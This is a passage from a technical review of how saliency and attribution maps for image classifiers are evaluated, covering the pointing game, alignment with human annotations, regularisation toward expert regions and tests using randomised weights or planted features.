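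Grad-CAM did poorly because, in this detector, its map for one person also highlighted other people, so it couldn't explain an individual detection. The pointing game can therefore expose a serious defect in a method, at least when there is independent reason to think the highlighted objects were irrelevant.

On the brain scans, the two kinds of test disagreed.

| Map | Pointing game | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
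|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 30.7% | 0.492 | 0.806 |
| HiResCAM | 25.4% | 0.442 | 0.840 |
| Grad-CAM | 19.9% | 0.465 | 0.823 |

LayerCAM had the best pointing-game score of the eight existing methods in the study. But it did worse than the other two methods discussed here on deletion and insertion, and its maps hardly changed when the final layer was randomised. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore call its pointing-game score weak evidence of explanatory quality. They also have doubts about using deletion on medical images, because removing tissue produces scans unlike any the network has seen. And they ran LayerCAM on the deepest layer to make it comparable with the other methods, although its designers intended it for shallower layers. Still, the randomisation result doesn't depend on deletion, and it is hard to see how a map that barely changes when the classifier stops working could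 be the best explanation of that classifier.

So a shared model isn't enough to make the comparison fair. The score may correctly rank two versions of one method that differ in a minor setting, because they probably make similar mistakes. It may be less reliable for two methods built on different principles, because their mistakes may differ.

### What high scores suggest about the model

Another defence treats the shared-feature assumption as a finding. The attribution method isn't given the annotators' boxes, and usually the classifier isn't either. If the maps still highlight the objects, the most likely explanation is that the classifier uses them. *Ablation Path Saliency* makes a similar argument. In its test on 1,000 PASCAL VOC pictures, Grad-CAM scored 90.5%, compared with 70.9% for always pointing at the middle. On the difficult pictures, the scores were 80.4% and 41.9%, so the position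 of the objects can't explain the result.

This is decent evidence that the classifier often uses something on or near the object. It doesn't establish the shared-feature assumption, because an object has many features. Petsiuk and colleagues show a detector that recognised a laptop by the Apple logo. Their map would count as a hit because the logo is on the laptop, but people wouldn't define a laptop by its logo. An expert's mark on a small lesion is more specific than a box around a laptop, but the model may still use something about the lesion that the expert ignores.

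The defence also leaves unclear how high a good method should score. If a classifier uses the objects in 90% of pictures, a faithful method should score 90%, and one that scores 97% is probably worse. Nobody can set this limit without already knowing what the classifier uses. The problem affects *Ablation Path Saliency*, whose own method scored 84.3%, six points less than Grad-CAM. The paper leaves open whether this is a deficiency. It suggests that, since the method is faithful by construction, the extra misses might reflect a greater sensitivity to odd behaviour by the classifier. Readers can't tell from the scores whether the method is worse than Grad-CAM or more faithful to a flawed classifier.

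The reasoning is also circular, because the maps are supposed to show that the classifier uses the objects, and that use is supposed to show that the maps are accurate. Someone who doubts the maps will not accept them as evidence of what the classifier uses. Covering the objects and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy falls avoids this problem, but then the evidence for the assumption comes from that experiment and not from the high scores.

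The result also doesn't carry over from photographs to other images. PASCAL VOC pictures mostly show large, familiar objects. On the brain scans, Grad-CAM hit the tumour only one time in five, although the classifier was right 98% of the time. By this defence's reasoning, the low hit rate should count as evidence that the classifier often relies on something else, or that the maps are too coarse or wrong.

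### Explanation alignment

If disagreement with experts may come from the model, perhaps it should count against the model. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, propose exactly that. They don't use the overlap between maps and human marks to grade attribution methods. They average it over a dataset and report it next to accuracy as a property of the model:

explanation alignment = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ

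Here N is the number of images and Aᵢ is the agreement on image i, measured by IoU or by a hit in the pointing game. The aim is to learn how often the model is right for the right reasons. This aim makes the objection an advantage, because a low score for the X-ray model would be a correct warning about the hospital marker.

Their experiments show that the score can distinguish between networks with similar accuracy. They added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits and trained two networks. For one network the colour always matched the digit, and for the other it was random. Both were more than 98% accurate on test images with matching colours. But the maps' highest point was on the digit in 69.9% of images for the network trained on random colours, and in 4.8% for the network trained on matching colours.

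They repeated the test with photographs of faces, using networks that judge whether a person is smiling. One network was trained on pictures in which smiling went with black hair and not smiling with blond hair. On test pictures with a similar bias, it was 93.6% accurate, slightly better than a network trained on balanced pictures. The biased network's Grad-CAM maps never peaked on the mouth, while the balanced network's did 26.3% of the time.

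Finally, they trained three networks on the same balanced pictures. All three were 92% or 93% accurate, but their maps peaked in different places.

| Network | Peak on the mouth | Peak on the nose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 0.2% | 54.3% |
| C | 39.0% | 29.8% |

A developer who expects people to wear masks would want to know this. Bang and colleagues suggest choosing a network that doesn't depend on the mouth, or combining several networks that use different parts of the face.

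These conclusions hold only if the maps are faithful. With faithful maps, the X-ray model gets the correct alignment score of 60%. With a method that always highlights the lungs, the same model scores 100%, and the hospital approves a system that relies on a printed marker in 40 of 100 cases. Unfaithful maps can also give a good model a low score, by spreading their weight over parts of the image that the model doesn't use. When the score is used as a safety check, the most dangerous errors are scores that are too high, and plausible but unfaithful maps cause these errors.

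The results for the digits are convincing because Bang and colleagues had evidence besides the saliency maps. When they randomised the colours of the squares, the accuracy of the network trained on matching colours dropped from 99.6% to 46.1%. The biased smile network's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 66.2% on balanced pictures. These drops show that the networks depended on the planted or biased cue. For networks A, B and C, the maps are the only evidence that they use different parts of the face. A simple test would be to cover the mouth, which should reduce network A's accuracy much more than network B's if the maps are right.

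This matters because the main attraction of explanation alignment is that developers can use it without already suspecting a specific problem. Developers who suspect the coloured squares can randomise them instead of using the score, but those who suspect nothing have only the maps to rely on.

Bang and colleagues acknowledge that saliency methods can produce misleading explanations, and they hope that averaging over many decisions will correct for occasional mistakes. This works if the mistakes are random. But a method biased towards highlighting the lungs makes the same mistake every time, so averaging over a thousand X-rays only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

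Their survey of 195 ImageNet classifiers shows how much the score depends on the saliency method. IoU alignment scores ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients, and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which they could apply to 150 of the networks. Transformers also scored lower than convolutional networks, but transformers process an image in square patches, and their gradient maps often come out as rectangles. Bang and colleagues therefore advise against comparing scores across the two types and recommend using the same saliency method for all the models in a comparison. This removes one source of confusion, but it doesn't help if the method is more faithful for some models than for others, as the transformer results suggest it can be.

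Even with faithful maps, a low score only means that the model and the annotator differ. Network B peaked on the mouth 0.2% of the time, and the network with the hair bias 0% of the time, though the mouth regions came from different annotations, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. Network B learned from balanced pictures and seems to use the middle of the face, which also changes when someone smiles, yet a score based on the mouth alone makes it look as suspect as the biased network. Bang and colleagues deal with this by scoring a network against several regions, but someone still has to think of the regions in advance and decide which are acceptable reasons.

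Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest a more cautious use of the same idea, in which a clinician reviews any case where the map falls far outside the region they consider relevant, even if the prediction is correct. Disagreement is a useful reason for review whether the map, the model or the outline is wrong. Agreement is harder to use because the map may have looked the same for any model.

Developers who train models to agree with experts have a further reason not to rely on the maps. Explanation regularisation adds this agreement to the training objective, so we would expect the score to rise whether or not the model has changed what it bases its output on. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* warns that a heatmap more tightly concentrated on a lesion doesn't show that the pixels there have the most influence on the output.

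*Saliency-R1* (2026), which trains a vision-language model with a reward for aligned saliency maps, includes a test that avoids this difficulty. The researchers added noise to either the foreground or the background of the test images and measured how much accuracy the model lost. The trained model lost more accuracy than the original when the noise was in the foreground, and less when it was in the background. This is evidence that the trained model had come to depend more on the foreground, and it doesn't rely on the saliency maps being accurate. The test doesn't show which features of the foreground the model uses.

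In the master's thesis *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) argues that researchers should judge saliency maps by their faithfulness to the model and not by their "compliance with human cognition". Sakowicz still uses the pointing game, but alongside a test that alters parts of the image in the order the map ranks them. If a map does well on that test but misses the annotated object, the classifier may have learned an effective but counterintuitive way to recognise the object. The miss can then be treated as information about the classifier, because the other test has already given some reason to trust the map.

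## Whether models use the features that people use

The shared-feature assumption is a claim about particular models, so researchers can test it. The largest tests use ClickMe maps, for which players painted the parts of ImageNet photographs that they thought mattered for recognition. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared these maps with saliency maps from 84 image classifiers and found that, above a certain level of accuracy, more accurate classifiers had saliency maps that matched the players' maps less closely.

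### Accuracy and agreement on ImageNet

Fel and colleagues wanted an attribution method that would run on every network without special settings, so they chose plain gradients. For each photograph, they averaged the players' maps and computed the rank correlation between that average and the network's map. They then divided the mean correlation by 0.66, which is how well the maps from two random halves of the players correlate with each other:

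agreement = (mean correlation between network and human maps) / 0.66

A network therefore scores 100% if it matches the players as well as the two halves match each other. DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38%, a correlation of only about 0.25. Among more accurate networks, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as BagNet33, which is only 63% accurate. Clicktionary maps of 200 other pictures showed a similar trade-off.

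Fel and colleagues also averaged all the ClickMe maps into a single map, which is brightest near the middle, and compared it with the maps of individual photographs. For 42 of the 84 networks, this average map predicted the players' choices at least as well as the network's own gradients did.

Messy gradients may partly explain why accurate networks agree less with people, so the lower agreement doesn't by itself show that these networks rely on things people ignore. In Bang and colleagues' survey of ImageNet classifiers, agreement depended heavily on the attribution method, and transformers often had blocky gradient maps. If newer architectures have messier gradients, their measured agreement will fall even when they use the same features as older ones.

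Another experiment by Fel and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't need saliency maps of the networks. They gave 199 people the same rapid animal-spotting task that Linsley and colleagues had used to check the ClickMe maps. This time, the pictures showed between 1% and 100% of the parts chosen by Clicktionary players, against scrambled noise. The networks classified the same pictures, and the researchers compared how fast people's and networks' accuracy rose as more of these parts appeared. The more accurate networks again tended to be less like people, and the closest match was BagNet33.

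This is better evidence than the gradient maps, although the test pictures were very unusual. Networks trained on whole photographs may perform badly on fragments surrounded by noise for reasons that have little to do with the features they normally use.

Fel and colleagues suggest two explanations for the trade-off and consider them equally likely. The best networks may have become better than people at the task, or they may be relying on shortcuts in ImageNet, whose labels contain many errors.

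### Whether the trade-off holds for newer models

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, repeated the comparison with models from TIMM, a public library that covers about a decade of computer vision. A version of ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to fool a network, agreed most with the human ClickMe maps and captured about half of their variance. Agreement dropped steeply among more accurate models, some of which relied on backgrounds and watermarks, according to their maps.

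The peak was a robust network, which may not be a coincidence. *Sparks of Explainability* also links robustness to human-like explanations, in networks whose output can never change much faster than their input. Such networks may use more human-like features, or they may just have smoother gradients, which look more like something a person painted.

The 2025 paper also compares networks with monkey brains, again without saliency maps. Researchers use a network's internal activity to predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to pictures. These predictions improved as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, then got worse as it rose further. EVA-02, which is more accurate than people on ImageNet, predicted the neurons no better than a network from 2019. These results make it less likely that the trade-off is purely an artefact of gradients, though they don't show which parts of a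 picture a network uses.

EVA-02, from 2023, is the newest model that the paper names among those it tested, so it is unclear whether the trade-off holds for the vision models of 2025 and 2026. Testing this with gradient maps would require access to a model's weights, which companies usually keep secret for their strongest systems. Extrapolating from the older models would be risky, because agreement depends on how a network was trained as well as on its accuracy.

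Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, show this by training 11 versions of one network with the same architecture and data. They varied only a number α, which balances two goals:

objective = α × (learn what images look like) + (1 − α) × (learn to label them)

Agreement with ClickMe maps was highest at α = 0.3, and lower for networks that learned only to label or only to model images. In five other comparisons with human vision, such as judging how glossy a surface is, the best α also lay between the extremes, though usually nearer to 0.5. So the trend towards less human-like networks may partly result from training them mainly to get labels right. The study covers only one family of networks, so it can't show whether today's largest models have the same trade-off.

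### The same regions for people and a network

When a human map and a saliency map disagree, the comparison can't show whether the fault lies with the network, the saliency map or the people. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues therefore had people and a network classify the same image regions.

They used the 60 photographs from their earlier study of gaze and drawing, and blacked out all but 5% of each. The visible part was chosen using people's deliberate gaze, people's drawings, Grad-CAM or XRAI, which divides an image into segments and ranks them using Integrated Gradients. In the first of three experiments, 24 people read a word such as "lighthouse", saw a region and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. The network tested was the ResNet-152 that Grad-CAM and XRAI were explaining, and it succeeded if the right label was among its top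 five out of 365.

| Source of the visible region | Objects: people's response time | Objects: network correct | Landscapes: people's response time | Landscapes: network correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 881 ms | 35% | 1,006 ms | 5% |
| Drawing | 850 ms | 80% | 974 ms | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 980 ms | 30% | 987 ms | 15% |
| XRAI | 962 ms | 50% | 1,141 ms | 0% |

The network recognised lighthouses and windmills much better from the regions people had outlined than from the regions Grad-CAM had highlighted to explain the network's decisions. This weakly supports the shared-feature assumption, since it means that the people's regions contained features the network could use. It also counts against Grad-CAM, because the network could recognise only 6 of the 20 objects from Grad-CAM's regions.

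The network may still use other features when given the whole picture, just as people may not need the parts that Clicktionary players uncovered. The gaze result is also a reason for caution. Gaze and drawings selected much the same content, and people did equally well with both in most cases, but the network's success rate fell from 80% with drawings to 35% with gaze. Müller and colleagues suspect that the scattered, sharp-edged blobs in the gaze regions caused the drop.

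The results also depended on how much of the picture was visible. With 5% visible, the network recognised none of the offices and dining rooms, whichever method had chosen the region. XRAI's regions were also the hardest for people to interpret in these scenes. But once more than 30% of each picture was visible, XRAI's regions raised the network's success rate to about 90%, the highest of the four. A ranking of human and machine maps can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of region size.

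### A hospital shortcut and an overlooked tissue

Medicine has examples of both explanations that Fel and colleagues gave for the trade-off. Some models differ from people because they take shortcuts, and others because they use real evidence that people overlook.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, and about 1% of those from the US National Institutes of Health did. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

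Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. They then selected training images so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital system as at the other. This improved the network's results on X-rays from those two systems but not on X-rays from Indiana, which is strong evidence that the network had learned to use the source of the image.

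*Systematic analysis of breast cancer morphology uncovers stromal features associated with survival* (Beck, Sangoi and colleagues, 2011) describes a very different case. Pathologists grade breast cancer mainly by looking at the cancer cells. A program called C-Path instead measured 6,642 features of microscope images, including features of the stroma, the connective tissue around the cancer cells. The researchers used these features to build a statistical model of survival. Three features of the stroma were more strongly associated with survival than the features of the cancer cells were. Researchers had not previously recognised the structure of the stroma as a predictor of survival. The model's score predicted survival in a group of Dutch patients and in a separate group of 328 patients from Vancouver.

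If specialists had outlined the lungs in the X-rays and the cancer cells in the microscope images, faithful maps highlighting the metal token and the stroma would miss the outlines. The experts would be wrong about what both models use. They would still be right that a pneumonia model should use the lungs, so the X-ray model should be rejected or retrained. But they would be wrong to insist that a survival model should use only the cancer cells, and pathologists should learn from the breast cancer model.

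An overlap score is low in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Results from other hospitals help more. The pneumonia network did worse in Indiana, while the breast cancer score still worked in Vancouver. Even these results aren't conclusive, because a shortcut will keep working at any hospital that shares it, and a real sign of disease may be less useful in a different population. Someone also has to explain why the feature should matter. A metal token has no plausible connection with pneumonia, but the tissue around a tumour could well affect how the tumour grows.

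### Training models to match people

If models don't use the features that people use, developers can try to make them. Linsley and colleagues did this with the ClickMe maps. They added an attention module to ResNet-50, which learns to strengthen or weaken the network's activity at each location, and trained it with the loss

total loss = classification loss + λ Σ ‖R/‖R‖ − A/‖A‖‖

R is the human map, A is the module's attention map, and the sum runs over the layers that contain the module. Each map is divided by its size so that only the pattern counts. The number λ sets how much the human maps matter, and a value of 6 improved both classification and agreement with people.

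| Network | Classification errors | Variation in human maps explained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 43.6% |
| With the attention module | 53.9% | 64.2% |
| With the module and ClickMe maps | 49.3% | 88.6% |

The last column is relative to how well players agree with each other. The error rates are high because the networks learned from only about 300,000 images. Boxes around the objects worked less well than ClickMe maps, so the detail in the maps seems to matter. The maps didn't help a ResNet-50 without the attention module.

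The "neural harmonizer", which Fel and colleagues developed, doesn't need a special module. It compares the human map φ with the network's own gradient map g:

loss = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + classification loss + λ₂ Σ θ²

Pᵢ shrinks a map to the i-th of several resolutions, so the two maps have to match in broad outline as well as in detail. The function z rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The plus sign keeps only the values above the mean, so the network has to match people on the important parts of the image, but not on how unimportant the rest is. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights θ.

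Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. A vision transformer's agreement with ClickMe maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. Two of the other networks also improved on both measures, while EfficientNetB0 became much more human-like but hardly more accurate. The trade-off therefore applies to networks trained in the usual way, but not to all accurate networks. Other kinds of human guidance may make networks worse at some tasks, however. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that training networks to match people's judgments of similarity helps with image retrieval but may hurt classification.

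*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) constrains the model less. It divides an image into 50 pieces and uses the attribution method LIMA to find a small set of pieces that supports the model's decision. If the most influential piece lies mostly outside the region that people marked, the loss penalises that piece's support for the decision. A second penalty applies when later pieces from outside the region add too much support. Neither penalty applies when the model's answer is wrong or the model isn't confident.

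The table compares this training with ordinary fine-tuning on Saliency-Bench, a set of photographs with outlined objects.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary → aligned | Pointing game, ordinary → aligned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.8% → 65.5% | 52.3% → 56.5% |
| Vision transformer | 51.5% → 56.9% | 43.6% → 54.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 55.0% → 55.9% | 62.4% → 69.8% |

On a second dataset, accuracy gains ranged from almost nothing for CLIP to five points for the vision transformer. Chen and colleagues also trained an AI agent that taps buttons on a phone screen, and its success rate rose from 84.6% to 89.2%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 65 taps, in which case the agent got three more taps right.

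### Whether the training changes the model or only the map

As with other forms of explanation regularisation, higher agreement alone is weak evidence that these models came to use human features, because each group scored the same kind of map it had used in training. Linsley and colleagues used attention maps, Fel and colleagues used gradients, and Chen and colleagues used LIMA. Chen and colleagues also used LIMA to score rival methods that had been trained with other kinds of map. They chose LIMA because they consider it the most faithful method available, but the choice still gave their own approach an advantage.

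The gains in accuracy are more informative, since a network can't classify new images better unless its computation has changed, but they don't show which features it now uses. Chen and colleagues also report that their models were more robust when random noise was added to the test images. The aligned models were more accurate on noisy images, but the noise lowered the aligned CLIP's accuracy by 3.9 points and the ordinary CLIP's by only 0.8.

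Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, show how much agreement can change without a matching change in accuracy. They took a chest X-ray network and used the radiologists' outlines from the benchmark of seven saliency methods to fine-tune two copies, one to keep its Grad-CAM maps inside the outlines and the other to keep them outside. The loss combined the usual classification loss with the squared difference between the map and either the outline or everything outside it. They tested both copies on separate X-rays for atelectasis, in which part of a lung collapses, and for an enlarged outline of the heart and the centre of the chest.

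| Network | Collapsed lung: AUROC | Collapsed lung: hit rate | Enlarged outline: AUROC | Enlarged outline: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 11% | 0.83 | 36% |
| Trained to point inside | 0.84 | 58% | 0.87 | 93% |
| Trained to point outside | 0.83 | 3% | 0.87 | 0% |

For the enlarged outline, two networks with the same AUROC had hit rates of 93% and 0%. The training may have changed the evidence each network uses. This is possible because the lungs beside an enlarged heart show its silhouette about as well as the heart itself does. If so, the shared-feature assumption fails, because a network can do equally well with or without the experts' region, and we can't infer from its accuracy whether it uses that region. Alternatively, the training may have changed the maps and left the networks' reasons much as they were. In that case the maps are unreliable, because a developer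 can produce expert-looking maps for a model that doesn't reason like an expert.

Baniecki and colleagues conclude that comparisons with experts mainly evaluate the model, or at least the model and explanation method together, rather than the method alone. But when they repeated the training with other networks and attribution methods, the effect on the maps was often small, and with LRP it nearly vanished. Accuracy sometimes fell too. In one case, the AUROC was 0.759 for the network trained to point inside and 0.605 for the one trained to point outside.

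The best evidence that such training can change more than the saliency map comes from the harmonizer. In the experiment with partly hidden animals, harmonized networks made decisions more like people's, although Fel and colleagues had not trained them to do so. Linsley, Feng and Serre add that harmonized networks predict the activity of monkeys' neurons better and respond to adversarial attacks more as people do. None of these tests depends on a saliency map of the network, so smoother gradients alone can't explain the results.

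Training could therefore make the expert comparison fairer by increasing the share of decisions in which the model relies on the experts' region. But researchers would have to confirm this with a test that doesn't use the maps. They would also have to leave out the attribution method used in training, since its maps may match the experts' region whatever the model relies on. The comparison would then provide some evidence about the remaining methods on that model, but much weaker evidence about how they perform on models not trained to agree with people.

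Chen and colleagues warn that human expectations may be incomplete or biased, and that training a model on them can "suppress valid evidence". If Beck and colleagues had trained their breast cancer model to rely only on the cells that pathologists grade, it would have agreed better with the pathologists but lost the three features of the stroma.

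## Tests that do not rely on human expectations

An expert's marks can't show what a model relies on, so some researchers test attribution methods without them. They randomize the model's weights, plant a feature in its training data or remove parts of its input, and then check whether the attribution maps are consistent with the result. These tests don't assume that the model and the expert use the same features, but they do make other assumptions.

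### Scrambling the weights and labels

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when someone erases the learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and made a new map after each step. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained another network on them. That network memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but could only guess on new ones. If a method produces much the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the method can't be explaining how images relate to labels.

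Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. It is a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, also failed.

The maps that failed looked convincing. They traced the outline of the bird or other object, much like an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone who sees the outline of a bird may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird. In the reversed Peekaboom game, crowd workers recognised food better from pixels selected by guided backpropagation than from those selected by plain gradients, although only plain gradients passed the randomisation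 tests.

A network with one layer shows where the edges come from. It slides a 3-by-3 filter with weights w over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

gradient(i, j) = Σ a(i+k, j+l) · w(k, l)

where the sum runs over the nine positions around the pixel, and a is 1 where the filter's result was positive and 0 where it was not. In an evenly coloured area all nine values of a are the same, so every pixel there has the same gradient. At an edge some are 1 and others 0, so the gradient is different. The map therefore shows the edges whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

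For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The bird was still visible in the maps after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the sizes of the scores stayed similar. But the signs changed, so the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients does something close to it, so the picture remains visible in the map. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have the value zero, so their scores are zero too.

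Even a faithful map can show that resemblance. If a score measures a pixel's contribution compared with an all-black image, a pixel already black contributes nothing in any network, so a faithful map should be blank there before and after randomisation. The weight test assumes that a faithful map of the scrambled network would differ from the original network's map, which is likely for most photographs but not guaranteed.

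Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as a way to rule methods out, and passing them is only weak evidence for a method. A procedure that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass easily, since its maps would change completely with the weights. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the maps changed when the network's layers were randomised. The researchers took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but it shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

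### Making a model use a known feature

To check whether a map is right about a model, researchers have to know what the model uses. An expert's outline may leave out useful evidence, but an experimenter who controls the data can plant a feature and make sure there is no useful evidence outside it, so an accurate model has to use that feature.

Adding a watermark to every picture of one class doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on it, because the model may still recognise the object instead. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier test, in which researchers had given dogs and birds different backgrounds and assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data, it was highly accurate with the background alone, the animal alone and both together.

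They solve this by first weakening the link between the original images and their labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and swap it otherwise. A model that uses only the original image then has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. They then add the watermark according to the new label. If r is 0.5, the new labels are random and only the watermark predicts them. A model that ignores the watermark has a less than one in 10⁴⁰ chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right. An accurate model must therefore be using the watermark, and a faithful map should put nearly all its weight there.

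Zhou and colleagues did this with photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse. They planted five kinds of feature, including watermarks, blurring and shifts in colour, and trained 100 networks, 70 of which were more than 95% accurate. None of the five attribution methods they tested reliably put its weight in the right place. SHAP, which estimates a feature's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other features, did best. On average it put 69% of its weight on the planted region, but that region covered 40% of the image, so a uniform map would have put 40% of its weight there.

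SHAP was also better at revealing conspicuous watermarks than faint ones, though people most need help finding the faint ones. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. If only one class has a watermark, a network can use its absence as an equally good clue to the other class, and a faithful map should then highlight the empty corner.

When r is above 0.5, the bird keeps some value as evidence, so a method has to divide the credit between the bird and the watermark. One accepted way is the Shapley value, which averages what each clue adds to accuracy when it comes first and when it comes second. Suppose r is 0.8 and the model is always right. Its accuracy would be 50% with no clues, at most 80% with only the bird, and 100% with only the watermark. The watermark adds 50 points if it comes first and at least 20 if it comes second, an average of at least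 35. The bird adds at most 30 points if it comes first and none if it comes second, an average of at most 15. The watermark should therefore get at least 35/50, or 70%, of the credit. SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values, but of the planted features, it followed this pattern only for watermarks.

The same procedure works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to beer reviews, then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in reviews labelled positive and with "a" in those labelled negative. A network with an attention mechanism, which weights the words before combining them, was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention, so a reader looking at the attention weights would have been unlikely to discover that the network relied on them.

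### Captions, trojans and artificial birds

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues studied whether people can tell from saliency maps which of two features a network uses. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption such as "cab" on them. They trained four networks, varying how often the caption was wrong, and tested each on pictures without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, they concluded that it had relied on the picture.

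Fifty people then looked at maps from two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method gave the right impression, the other did not.

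The maps did poorly, although the correct answer is less certain here than it was for the birds. A network that can recognise a cab without a caption may still use the caption when there is one, just as the spam filter can react to either of two words. People may also have made some of the mistakes by misreading accurate maps. Kim and colleagues also tested their own method, TCAV, which measures how strongly a network's output responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. TCAV's scores closely matched the results on pictures without captions.

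In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on networks with a trojan, a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain patch appears in the picture. Because the patch triggers the wrong answer, an attribution map for that answer should highlight the patch. They scored each method by how well its maps correlated with the patch's location, and included an edge detector for comparison.

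They also measured the average difference between each map and a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Most of the methods usually did better than the edge detector on this measure, but all except one nearly always did worse than a blank map. The exception was a simple method that Zeiler and Fergus had introduced a decade earlier.

A map can lose to a blank one on this measure and still show people where the patch is. Suppose the patch covers 4% of the picture. The blank map is wrong only on the patch, so its average difference is 0.04. Another map scores every pixel on the patch at 0.5 and every other pixel at 0.05. Anyone could find the patch with it, but its average difference is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.068, which is worse. If all the scores lie between 0 and 1, a map beats the blank one only when more than half its weight is on the patch. Even a map with one bright pixel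 on the patch and nothing else would beat it. The result therefore shows that most of the methods put a lot of weight outside the patch, but people might still have been able to spot the patch.

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth generated all their pictures by computer. They designed 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They could remove a part, such as the beak, render the bird again and measure how far the network's score for the species fell. Networks can react oddly to pictures with pieces missing, so the researchers included birds with missing parts in the training data.

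They measured correctness by comparing two rankings of the five parts, one by how much weight the map gave each part and the other by how far the score fell without it:

correctness = 1/2 + (average rank correlation) / 2

A map that swaps the two most important parts but has the rest in order has a rank correlation of 0.9 and a correctness of 0.95. A random order has an average correctness of 0.5. The researchers tested 24 combinations of explanation method and network, and all of them were weak on correctness. The methods tended to find the important parts but couldn't reliably rank them by importance. The ranking of the methods also changed between networks, so the best method for one network may not be the best for another.

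Some of the errors may come from the test itself. Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time, which assumes the network handles each part separately, and they acknowledge that a real network need not. If the beak or the tail alone is enough to identify a species, the test will rate both as unimportant.

### From planted features to natural ones

Planted features are usually compact and artificial, and the experimenter knows exactly where they are. The evidence in a medical scan may be a slight change of texture across a whole organ, mixed with several other signs. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the scores depended on whether the planted feature was a watermark, a blur or a change of colour, even with the same photographs and type of network. Success with watermarks is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on tumours.

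We learn more when a method fails such a test than when it passes. If it misses a watermark that decides every answer, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler feature in a more complicated model. Hesse and colleagues defend their artificial birds on similar grounds, but recommend using them alongside tests on natural images.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers do a "dry run" before explaining a real model. The developers would train a model that has to use a known feature and check that their attribution method reveals it. A hospital worried about printed markers could get a directly useful result by planting such markers. One worried about an unknown change in tissue would have to plant something much more lifelike, which Zhou and colleagues hope image-generating models will make possible.

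### Removing pixels

Removal tests need no planted feature, so researchers can run them on the model they want to explain. In the deletion test, they remove the highest-ranked pixels first, for instance by painting them grey. They then summarise the fall in the model's score as the area under a curve, as in this invented example.

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
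| Map A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.31 |
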